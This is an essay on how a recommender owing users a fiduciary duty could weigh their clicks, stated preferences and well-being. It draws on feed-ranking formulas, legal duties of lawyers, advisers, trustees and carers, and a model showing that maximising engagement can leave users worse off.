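# Users' momentary and reflective preferences under a fiduciary best-interests standard

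## What does a loyal recommender have to decide?

A recommender is a system that selects and orders content, products or advice for a particular user. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube and the goods at the top of a shop's page. Some legal scholars and legislators have proposed that the companies that run them should owe users the kind of duty a trustee owes a beneficiary or a lawyer owes a client. The law calls a person under that duty a fiduciary. A fiduciary must use her power for the other person's good, so she needs some view of what that good is and how far the other person's wishes define it. Forming that view is harder for a recommender because a user leaves several records of what she wants, and they often do not match. She may click on one post, tell a survey that she would rather see another, and feel better after reading a third.

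### How a feed ranks posts

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe four usual stages between opening an app and seeing a feed. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. A quick search that uses little computing power then narrows what remains, sometimes billions of items, to a pool of plausible candidates. A ranking stage scores each candidate, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to break up a run of posts from the same source. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the pool for X's "For You" timeline holds about 1,700 posts, including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow as well as those she does.

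The score decides most of what she sees. Machine-learning models estimate, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click, like, reply or share, or how many seconds she will spend on it. A formula called a value model then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, an account of Instagram's feed by engineers at Meta, write it as

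s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

where c is a candidate post, each p is a predicted reaction to it and each w is the weight on that reaction. (Instagram's working formula also multiplies some groups of terms together, a complication they set aside.)

A recommender's ranking depends on how much weight it gives each predicted reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes X's 2023 algorithm as giving a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 5% of a like, while post B has 0.5%, 4% and 20%. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives A 0.305 and B about 0.21, so A ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. With only that change, A scores 0.135 and B 0.165, so B ranks higher even though the predictions are the same. I think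 Li and Gao are right to distinguish predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding what it is worth, which is the platform's judgment.

Outsiders can rarely check that judgment. In the code that X released in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, a list or a setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

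### Why engagement became the target

Most of the reactions in these formulas are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Ziv Epstein, a researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says engagement dominates because it is easy to measure. Every scroll produces engagement data, whereas surveys cover a small fraction of users and a small fraction of posts.

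Platforms that sell advertising also have a financial reason to rank by predicted engagement, which keeps people on the platform longer. They earn more when people stay, and users' activity supplies data for targeting advertisements. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on public evidence and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds in such comparisons contain much besides engagement predictions, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of those predictions.

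Companies have also changed which behaviour they count. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to combine them with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. The combined measure was probably a better guide to what viewers valued, though YouTube still judged the change by whether they returned. Instagram's engineers tune their weights by running live experiments and checking the effect on a few headline company metrics. But platforms seldom rely on engagement alone. Five of the seven at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts.

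### What clicks, answers and moods measure

A momentary preference is what a person is inclined to choose in the moment, often on impulse. A reflective preference is what she endorses wanting after thinking about it. A platform observes neither directly. It can infer a preference from what she does, which economists call a revealed preference, or ask her and record a stated preference. It can also set preferences aside and measure her well-being, meaning how well her life is going, with a scale of mood, satisfaction or symptoms.

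It is tempting to treat behaviour as the record of impulse and survey answers as the record of reflection. Sometimes that works. Moehring and colleagues borrow an example in which a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host, taking this as a request, refills it. The guest had meant to eat better. But a user who searches for a lecture and watches it for an hour is acting on a considered wish, and a user who taps a survey button in mid-scroll may have considered nothing. (Formal models of users with inconsistent wishes come later.)

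Behaviour is a noisy guide to both momentary and reflective preferences. On Instagram, the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with her past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects her habits rather than the post. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) notes that an item's position in a list also affects what people choose.

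Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful because a reply takes reading and writing, while a repost takes one click. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Milli and colleagues, working with Twitter, assumed that a user did not value a tweet on which she clicked "See less often", and used those clicks to estimate how strongly other behaviours indicate value. They found that a repost was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. The two findings are compatible, since people can put a lot of effort into an angry reply, but they mean that a recommender cannot treat effort as a measure of value.

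Stated preferences also have problems. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people often misreport their preferences even in simple settings, and that they may form preferences while using the system, so they had no settled preference to report beforehand. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" And because platforms can ask each user only a few questions, they mostly rank by predicted answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, which is weak.

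Well-being is not a preference. Someone may want, on reflection, to read about a war even though doing so makes them feel worse. Well-being is also hard to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ) after one to six months. With effects that small, a platform would struggle to detect how a single post affects well-being.

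### What a fiduciary owes

*A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* (Miller, 2011) defines a fiduciary relationship as one in which a person holds discretionary power over another's practical interests. Trustees, company directors and lawyers are standard examples of people who hold such power. The person subject to it is the principal, which for a recommender is the user. Miller also complains that the common law has no agreed theory of why fiduciary relationships carry special duties.

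A feed resembles the standard fiduciary cases in one respect: the company operating it picks from a large pool on the user's behalf, and the user could not write a contract that fixed the order in advance. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, list such incomplete contracts among the usual justifications for fiduciary duties, along with the principal's vulnerability. They take no position on which computer systems the law should cover, and the law is unsettled. The duties would fall on the company, so "loyal recommender" is shorthand for a recommender whose operator meets them.

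The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the principal and not for herself or a third party, such as an advertiser. The duty of care requires competence and adequate information. A trustee who never reads the accounts may be loyal and still breach the duty of care.

Under a best-interests standard, a decision made for someone must serve that person's good. Her wishes count towards that good, but professions differ in how much weight they give them. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. A platform that hides the posts a user keeps clicking, for her sake, is at least close to paternalism, whether or not that is objectionable.

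### One user and three posts

Suppose Ruth opens her feed, and the operator is choosing among three posts: a political quarrel, a long explainer about pensions and a friend's news of a new job. For each post, the operator somehow has good figures for the chance that Ruth clicks on it, her answer from 1 to 5 when asked "Do you want to see this?", and the change in her mood an hour later on a ten-point scale.

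| Post | Predicted click | "Do you want to see this?" | Later mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 30% | 1 | −0.4 |
| Long explainer | 10% | 5 | +0.1 |
| Friend's news | 18% | 3 | +0.6 |

Each signal puts a different post at the top. Ranking the posts by clicks puts the quarrel first, then the friend's news, then the explainer. Ranking them by Ruth's answers reverses that order. Ranking them by mood puts the friend's news first, then the explainer, then the quarrel.

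Which post wins depends on the weight given to each measure, and even equal weights are a judgment, just as 13.5 for a reply was. If each column is rescaled so that the worst post gets 0 and the best gets 1, equal weights put the friend's news first with 0.63, ahead of the explainer on 0.50 and the quarrel on 0.33. The friend's news looks like a sensible compromise, as it never comes last in any column. But with 70% of the weight on Ruth's answers, 20% on mood and 10% on clicks, the explainer beats it by 0.80 to 0.59. With 70% on clicks, 20% on her answers and 10% on mood, the quarrel wins with 0.70.

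The quarrel comes last on two of the three signals, but whether it belongs at the bottom depends on why Ruth clicks. The table is consistent with three explanations. She may pick fights when she is tired and regret them. She may enjoy politics but not want to admit it in a survey. Or the quarrel may concern a campaign she works on, and she would accept a worse evening to keep up with it.

### Disloyalty and uncertainty

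Suppose the operator puts the quarrel first. It may have done so because clicks sell advertisements, while knowing or suspecting that another order would serve Ruth better. That is disloyalty, and it is the more familiar complaint about social media. The familiar remedies are rules against conflicts of interest, a different business model, and more disclosure. Moehring and colleagues, for example, would make platforms publish their ranking weights and the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

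If a charity ran the feed, with no advertisements or growth targets, and its staff cared only about serving Ruth, they would still have the same table and would still have to put one post first. Eliminating disloyalty would not remove their uncertainty about what loyalty requires.

Boutilier and colleagues at Google make a similar point from an engineering perspective. They begin with an imaginary recommender that is all-knowing, all-powerful and benevolent, and then drop the unrealistic assumptions. Without perfect knowledge, even a benevolent system can only estimate what its users prefer. Benthall and Shekman's design procedure also separates assessing the principal's best interests from being loyal to them. The designer makes the assessment first, and a loyal system is one aligned with it, so if the assessment is wrong, a loyal system will deliver the wrong feed.

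Some of the charity's uncertainty is factual, and the duty of care applies to it. The staff can ask Ruth better questions, ask again the next morning, or run longer experiments. They might learn that she stands by her wish for the explainer, or that she gave the answer she thought she ought to give. But they can't learn this way whether a wish she stands by should outrank a better mood. They could still disagree about that even if they knew her reasons and the exact value of every figure in the table.

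It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a company ranks by engagement out of disloyalty or out of uncertainty about what users want. A company that profits from clicks has a motive to resolve that uncertainty in its own favour by claiming that clicks show what people really want, which is sometimes true. An honest operator with poor survey data might also rely on behaviour because it has nothing better, so a feed ranked by engagement does not prove bad faith. To distinguish the two, an outsider would need to know whether the operator would have chosen the same weights if they earned it nothing, and has little chance of finding out without seeing the weights.

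## What do human fiduciaries owe someone whose wishes conflict?

Lawyers, financial advisers, trustees and carers have long had to act for people who want incompatible things, and the law has never given them a single rule for doing so. A lawyer who thinks her client is making a mistake must usually carry out the client's decision anyway, while a pension trustee may have to refuse a policy that many members support. The fiduciary's duty depends largely on whether the person can give instructions and on who set the purpose of the relationship.

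### Lawyers and the client's latest decision

In the United States, each state sets its own rules for lawyers, mostly by adapting a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 1.2, reproduced in the ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and to consult the client about how to pursue them. A few decisions belong to the client outright, such as whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead and whether to testify.

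The line between ends and means is only partly fixed. According to the comments in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical and tactical questions, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to third parties. If they still disagree about means, the rule doesn't determine whose view prevails. They should seek a compromise, and if that fails, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may dismiss her.

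Suppose a tenant tells his lawyer in March that he wants to take his landlord to trial, because he would regret giving in. In June, tired of the dispute, he wants to accept a poor offer. A good lawyer would remind him of what he said in March, but she can't refuse to settle on the ground that his earlier wish was what he really wanted. Even if he authorised her in March to act without consulting him again, he may revoke that authority at any time. A speaker in the ACTEC Foundation's *Professional Responsibility Rules When Dealing With Clients Who Have Diminished Capacity*, guidance from a body of estate lawyers, says the client decides even if the lawyer is convinced that the decision is "absolutely stupid".

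A different rule applies when a client has serious trouble making decisions. On 9 February 2026 the American Bar Association replaced its Model Rule 1.14, which covered clients with "diminished capacity", with a new version covering clients with "decision-making limitations" (American Bar Association, *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal*, 2026). Stanley (2026), a Michigan legal-aid lawyer, sets out the text in *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* and urges her state to adopt it. A client has such limitations if she has substantial difficulty taking in or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions, even with appropriate support. Her lawyer must still keep the relationship as ordinary as reasonably possible.

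The lawyer may act to protect the client only if she reasonably believes that the client has these limitations, is at risk of substantial harm unless someone acts, and cannot adequately deal with that risk alone. Protection can be as mild as giving the client time to reconsider. If someone else asks a court to appoint a guardian and the client objects, the client's lawyer may not argue for the appointment. *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026) describes the analysis as essentially the same as under the old rule. The amended rule binds lawyers only in states that adopt it, and Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026) reported in June that several states were considering adoption.

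The new rule's comments include something like a reflective preference. When a lawyer judges how limited a client is, one factor is whether a decision fits the client's known long-term commitments and values. This is evidence about the client's ability to decide, and it doesn't allow the lawyer to overrule an able client who acts out of character. One contributor to the New York State Bar Association's *Memo from COSAC to ABA Re Possible Amendments to Rule 1.14* (2025) wanted to delete the word "reasoned" from the draft, because clients without limitations are free to make unreasoned decisions. The ABA kept "reasoned, informed choices". The objection seems to me only partly right. Looking for consistency can hold disabled clients to a standard that nobody applies to others, but consistency is useful evidence when a client's ability is in real doubt.

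### Investment advisers and the client's objectives

An investment adviser in the United States is also a fiduciary, but she often has to find out what her client wants before she can act on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that an adviser must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", a phrase it takes from the legal scholar Arthur Laby. For a retail client, she must make a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, investment experience, financial sophistication and goals. If she advises the client over time, she will generally have to update this information, for instance when the client retires or divorces.

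The adviser must then reasonably believe that her advice is in the client's best interest, given those objectives. That involves asking whether the client is both able and willing to bear the risk. A risky fund is probably wrong for a rich client who hates losses, and also for a keen gambler with a small pension. The client's appetite for risk therefore doesn't determine by itself what the adviser may recommend.

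Suppose a client with a cautious retirement plan calls his adviser during a market rally, excited about penny stocks. The SEC expects the adviser to look especially hard at whether such stocks fit a retail client's objectives and tolerance for risk. If she recommends them merely because he is excited, she has probably breached her duty. The duty requires her advice to follow his considered objectives, but he can still buy the stocks elsewhere on impulse.

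An adviser and client can agree to narrow their relationship, for example to a single financial plan, if the adviser fully discloses the facts and the client gives informed consent. They cannot waive the fiduciary duty in general. The SEC applies the same duty to robo-advisers, automated services that recommend or manage investments. The SEC left open how the law treats impersonal advice, which doesn't claim to meet any particular person's needs.

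### Trustees and the beneficiaries' moral views

A trustee's goals come mainly from the terms of the trust, and beneficiaries usually can't change them by asking. The leading English case on what this means for investment is *Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984). The mineworkers' pension fund held about £3 billion. Five of its ten trustees, appointed by the miners' union and led by Arthur Scargill, wanted the fund to stop investing abroad, gradually sell its foreign holdings and pull out of industries that competed with coal.

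The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that the union's trustees would breach their duty by insisting on this. He reasoned that if a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests. Trustees must set aside their own political and moral views if the investments they dislike would do more for the beneficiaries.

But he accepted that the beneficiaries' own convictions could matter. If all of them were adults who condemned alcohol and tobacco, it might not benefit them to learn that they were earning more from trades they thought evil. "Benefit", he wrote, "is a word with a very wide meaning". He expected such cases to be very rare and put a heavy burden of proof on anyone claiming one. In another English case, a court let trustees give about a seventh of a fund to a charitable foundation at the request of its wealthy 21-year-old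 beneficiary, because meeting a moral obligation could count as a benefit to him. These rulings make it harder to separate what a person wants from what is good for her, since acting on her convictions may be part of her good.

Some critics discussed in *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* argue that *Cowan* had no basis in earlier authority. In 2014 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gave a more permissive account, summarised in its *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries*. In that account, trustees should consider anything financially material, including environmental or ethical issues that affect returns. They may also act on non-financial concerns, but only if they have good reason to believe members share them and if the decision doesn't risk a significant financial loss to the fund.

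A fund that drops tobacco shares because it expects lawsuits to reduce their value is making a financial judgment. If it drops them because members think tobacco is wrong, the decision has to pass both parts of the test. Suppose the fund would otherwise grow by 5% a year for 30 years. If the exclusion costs 0.05 percentage points a year, a lump sum ends up about 1.4% smaller. If it costs a full point, the sum ends up about 25% smaller. The test has no numerical threshold, but the second loss would surely be significant and the first might not be. Members' moral wishes therefore count, but there is a limit to how much money acting on them can cost the members.

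Beneficiaries can take control by varying or revoking the trust if they are all competent adults and are together entitled to all of the property, according to the summary of *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts*. This is hardly practical for a pension scheme with thousands of members and others yet to join.

### People who cannot decide for themselves

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires others to presume that a person can make her own decisions. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help her decide. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of, or disturbance in, her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to a particular matter at a particular time, so someone may be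 able to choose her lunch but unable to decide whether to sell her house.

Watching videos until three in the morning and regretting it later does not mean that an adult lacks capacity. Ordinary temptation isn't an impairment of the mind or brain, even when giving in to it turns out badly.

If a person lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. The Act sets out a procedure for working these out but does not define them. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and must help her take part as far as practicable. He must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Where practicable and appropriate, he must consult her carers. The list does not rank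 past and present wishes against each other.

A past wish can bind doctors in one situation, when an adult with capacity has made an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment. If the decision is valid and applies to the circumstances, doctors must follow it after she loses capacity. She can withdraw it while she still has capacity, and it stops being valid if she later does something clearly inconsistent with it remaining her fixed decision.

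The Supreme Court first considered best interests under the Act in the case of David James. He was 68 and had been in intensive care for about seven months when his hospital asked for a declaration that it could lawfully withhold resuscitation and other invasive treatment if he deteriorated (39 Essex Chambers, *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)*, 2013). The trial judge refused. The Court of Appeal granted the declaration after hearing new evidence about his condition, and James died before the case reached the Supreme Court.

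In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), Lady Hale held that the trial judge had been right on the evidence before him, though the patient's later decline justified the Court of Appeal's result. She said that decision-makers must consider a patient's welfare "in the widest sense", social and psychological as well as medical, and look at matters from his point of view. She rejected the suggestion that his wishes meant whatever a reasonable patient would want, and held that his own attitude mattered even if it was unusual.

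An incapacitated patient's wishes don't automatically prevail, but they can decide a case. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a judge declined to authorise the amputation of a man's infected leg, although he lacked capacity and was likely to die without the operation. The man's firm and long-standing opposition weighed heavily in that decision. Davidson (2014) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Best interests*, that such a patient's wishes can never prevail.

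### Would he have wanted it, or does he want it now?

A man who was a vegetarian on moral grounds for forty years now has advanced dementia. At mealtimes he reaches for the sausages on other people's plates and plainly enjoys them. His carers have to decide what to serve him.

One approach is substituted judgment, which means deciding as he would have decided. His record points to the vegetarian meal. His earlier self would have refused a sausage, but he might also have said that nobody should make a fuss about his dinner if he ever forgot his principles. Substituted judgment depends on what he would have wanted in that situation, and most people never say what they would want.

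Relatives also guess wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Some people, such as young children, may also have made no earlier decisions to extrapolate from. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.14 Client with Diminished Capacity* advises lawyers who represent minors not to use substituted judgment.

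Under the Mental Capacity Act, the carers would weigh the man's old convictions, his present pleasure, his health and any distress that refusal causes, and two conscientious carers could reach different answers. Lady Hale described the Act's test as still one of best interests, but with the person's preferences as an important component.

The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abandon the best-interests standard for adults. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), it argued that if supporters cannot establish what a person wants after significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". It also rejected tests of mental capacity as a ground for taking away a person's legal power to decide, because they discriminate against disabled people. Under this approach, the carers would try to work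 out what the man wants and set aside their own view of what would be good for him.

A person's will and preferences may conflict, as they seem to here. The psychiatrist George Szmukler, writing in *World Psychiatry* in 2019, proposed that a person's will consists of their deeply held and fairly stable values, while their preferences are the desires they express now. When the two clash, he would normally give priority to the will, so the man would get the vegetarian meal. The committee's phrase does not rank the two, so serving him the sausages would also be consistent with it.

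Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that a complete ban on deciding for others would leave some people with severe mental illness untreated and undermine their other rights. Supporters of the committee reply that professionals have long used "best interests" to substitute their own values for a disabled person's, and that good support often uncovers wishes that others had missed. This is a strong argument for trying harder to learn what a person wants. It doesn't help much with someone in an acute crisis whose wishes remain unclear or whose present demand could kill her. Somebody must then interpret her wishes, and their own view of what is good for her can easily influence the interpretation.

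### Is loyalty a prohibition or a command?

Lawyers also disagree about whether pursuing the principal's good is part of loyalty. On the narrow reading, loyalty consists of two prohibitions. Without the principal's informed consent, a fiduciary may not act where her interests conflict with his, and she may not profit from her position.

The prohibitions are strict. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries bought shares in a company in which the trust had a 27% stake. They acted honestly and the trust gained, but the House of Lords still made them hand over their profits, less an allowance for their work, because they had used their position without properly informed consent. Australia's High Court explicitly took the narrow reading in *Breen v Williams* (1996). A patient argued that her doctor's loyalty obliged him to show her his records, and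 the court refused to derive such a positive duty from the fiduciary relationship.

On the broad reading, a fiduciary must also use her power for the principal's good. The SEC comes close to this when it treats "best interest" as an overarching principle covering both care and loyalty. Some commenters on its draft wanted it to place the obligation under loyalty instead of care. The broad reading rests on the intuition that a trustee who takes no bribes but never looks at the investments has hardly been loyal. Defenders of the narrow reading agree that she has done wrong, but they call it carelessness or a breach of the trust's terms.

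This is partly a dispute over labels, but the labels affect the remedy. A disloyal fiduciary may have to give up her profit even if the principal lost nothing, whereas a careless one normally pays for the loss she caused. Strict liability suits a prohibition, because a fiduciary can comply by refusing the profit or asking for consent. She has no comparable way to guarantee the best outcome. *The shortform best interests duty* (*Trust Law International*, 2018) argues that a literal best-interests duty is dangerous, imprecise and unworkable. This criticism applies most strongly to a duty to achieve the best result. A duty like the adviser's, to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment about what is best, is much easier to meet.

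Under the narrow reading, the charity that ran Ruth's feed with no advertisements would satisfy loyalty almost by default. It would still owe her care, and it can't choose posts carefully without some idea of what it is choosing them for. The narrow reading moves the question of Ruth's good out of loyalty without removing it. (Proposals to impose duties of loyalty on platforms differ on the same point, and come up later.)

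### Which fiduciary does a recommender resemble?

| Role | Who decides the ends? | Who decides the means? | When may the fiduciary override a present wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with an able client | The client | Usually the lawyer, after consulting the client | Not for the client's own good; the lawyer may advise against it or withdraw |
| Lawyer whose client has decision-making limitations | The client, as far as possible | The lawyer, with extra support for the client | To prevent substantial harm that the client cannot adequately address |
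| Investment adviser | The client, through objectives the adviser must find out | The adviser, within the agreed scope | She may refuse to recommend an investment, but the client can buy it elsewhere |
| Pension trustee | The terms of the trust | The trustees | When members do not share the concern, or acting on it risks significant financial detriment |
| Decision-maker under the Mental Capacity Act | The decision-maker, guided by the person's wishes, values and welfare | The decision-maker, with regard to less restrictive options | When the person lacks capacity for that decision and her best interests require it |
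| Supporter under the UN committee's standard | The person | The person, with support | Not for her best interests; the supporter follows the best interpretation of her will and preferences |

A recommender most resembles the investment adviser. Both serve mostly competent adults and choose from more options than those adults could examine, and robo-advisers are recommenders that already have fiduciary duties. The adviser's duties also apply fairly well to a recommender. An operator could make a reasonable inquiry into what Ruth wants from her feed, update the answer when her life changes, and check that its ranking serves those aims.

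But an adviser's client usually comes with a financial purpose, and both can roughly measure success in money. Ruth may open her feed with no purpose in mind. An adviser can also interview a client at length before making a few recommendations, while a feed involves hundreds of small choices a day. And the adviser can decline to recommend the penny stocks while leaving her client free to buy them. A feed recommends a post by showing it, so if the operator ranks the political quarrel 900th, Ruth could in theory search for it, but she is unlikely to know it exists.

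The comparison with a lawyer works best when a user gives an explicit instruction. If Ruth mutes a topic, the operator should mute it, and should unmute it if she changes her mind, even if it thinks she was right the first time. Most of the time, though, she gives no instruction, and a click is a poor substitute for one because she is only responding to what is in front of her, whereas a lawyer's client hears about the alternatives and their consequences before deciding.

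Trustees, like recommenders, often have to infer what people want without instructions. The Law Commission's test also offers a way to honour users' values while limiting harm to their welfare. But a social media feed has no trust deed to set its purpose. Trustees must also choose one policy for all their members, whereas an operator can give different feeds to users who hate gambling content and users who enjoy it.

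Capacity law offers the most guidance on reconciling past wishes with present ones, but it is also the most dangerous model to borrow, because its best-interests test applies only after someone has established that a person cannot make the decision herself. Most adult users can make their own decisions, and the law would leave them free to read political quarrels all night. An operator can't respect that freedom simply by doing nothing, because it has to rank the posts before Ruth has decided anything.

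## Can a well-meaning recommender learn what users want from their clicks?

The charity that runs Ruth's feed has no advertisers to please, but most of what it knows about her comes from her past behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform in this position mathematically. The platform's only goal is to make its users better off, but it can observe how long they stay and not how much they benefit. Such a platform can make its users steadily worse off while its engagement figures improve, and so could a well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed using the same data.

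The difficulty extends beyond feeds. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict one thing when their designers hope to learn another. A recommender predicts clicks when its designers hope to learn users' preferences, and a medical algorithm predicts a radiologist's snap diagnosis when its designers hope to learn her considered one.

### A user with two systems

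The 2022 model represents Ruth as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether she opens the app. The party guest with the bowl of potato chips comes from the same paper. His system 2 has a certain number of chips in mind, but his system 1 eats the next chip regardless of how many he has already eaten.

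Ruth goes through the feed one item at a time, and three numbers describe the content:

- p, its moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When one does, she moves on to the next item automatically and system 2 has no say.
- q, its span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. Otherwise system 2 is done, and gets nothing further from the session.
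- v, its value, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.

A fourth number, W, is what Ruth would gain by spending the same time elsewhere. Setting W to 1 makes the arithmetic easy, and v = 2 then means an item is worth twice the alternative.

A visit then has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but Ruth keeps scrolling for as long as each item catches system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W and gives system 2 nothing. Adding the phases together gives

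expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, Ruth doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. She can make that decision without knowing p, q or v, as long as she has a fair idea of whether her visits tend to be worth it.

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers utility. If p is zero and the content is worth Ruth's time, a larger q lengthens her session and makes her happier, so the platform could reasonably treat time spent as a sign of benefit. Once p is above zero, a longer session could mean either that she found more to interest her or that she found it harder to stop.

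### Chips and salad

Suppose Ruth's feed starts with p = 0.5, q = 0.75 and v = 2. She wants four items on average and sees five. The charity tests two changes. One, "more salad", adds posts that hold her considered interest for longer, which raises q to 0.8. The other, "more chips", adds posts that are harder to scroll away from, which raises p to 2/3.

| Feed | p | q | v | Expected session (items) | Expected utility |
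|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| More salad | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| More chips | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Even more chips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Chips at the limit | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Chips past the limit | 0.81 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to six. The salad makes Ruth better off and the chips make her worse off, but an experiment that measures only session length would show the same result for both.

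If the charity is on the chips path, its figures will keep improving. At p = 0.8, Ruth looks at eight items per visit and gains nothing overall. A slightly higher p makes the average visit worse than staying away, so she stops coming and her session length drops from eight to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". She quits abruptly because system 2 may fail to end a session once she has started, so its only reliable defence is not to open the app. They prove that, whatever the starting values, if the content is worth the user's time to begin with and only moreishness changes, the feed that maximises session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

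Catchy posts are often better too, so the charity shouldn't assume it has to remove everything tempting. If value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p while q stays at 0.75, Ruth's utility is 4 at p = 0, climbs to 5 at p = 0.5, and then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, when she is seeing more than eleven items per visit. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only up to p = 0.5.

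### When longer sessions are a safe guide

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of all combinations of p, q and v that a platform could offer. The platform never sees these numbers. It chooses features such as a post's topic or length, and each choice puts the platform at some point on the manifold. Two theorems describe how the manifold's shape determines whether maximising engagement helps or hurts users.

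The first compares the content that maximises session length with the content that maximises utility. If the session-maximising content produces strictly longer sessions but strictly lower utility, it must either be more moreish than the utility-maximising content or have a longer span and a lower value.

The second possibility can arise without any impulsive behaviour. Say Ruth wants to learn how to fix a tap, and p is zero, so all her choices are reflective. A concise set of videos with q = 0.75 and v = 3 keeps her for four videos and gives her a utility of 8. A padded set with q = 0.9 and v = 1.5 keeps her for ten and gives her 5. A platform that chooses by session length still picks the padded set. So a recommender that filtered out every impulsive click could still be misled by the remaining behaviour.

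The second theorem gives conditions under which engagement works well. Suppose that no content has moreishness above some small α, and that the value of all content lies within β of a common level v₀. Then the feed that maximises engagement falls short of the best possible feed by no more than

2β × (expected session length on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and a session of five items on the best feed, Ruth could lose at most about 1.1 of a best possible utility of around 5. The loss shrinks towards zero as α and β do. A salad bar fits these conditions, but they are hard for a social feed to meet, because a friend's news and a stranger's quarrel are unlikely to be worth about the same. A platform also can't check the conditions by looking at session lengths.

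The model leaves out a good deal, including content that responds to what Ruth has just watched and changes in her tastes. Moreishness also differs from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person needs later.

### What else the charity could look at

Counting visitors would help. Suppose Tom uses the same feed but has better alternatives, so his W is 1.5. His expected utility on the starting feed is 0.5, so he visits. It rises to 1 after the salad change, and he still visits, but it falls to −1 after the chips change, and he stays away. The average session among visitors is six items after either change, but the chips feed has lost a user. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this pattern, in which fewer people visit and the remaining users stay longer.

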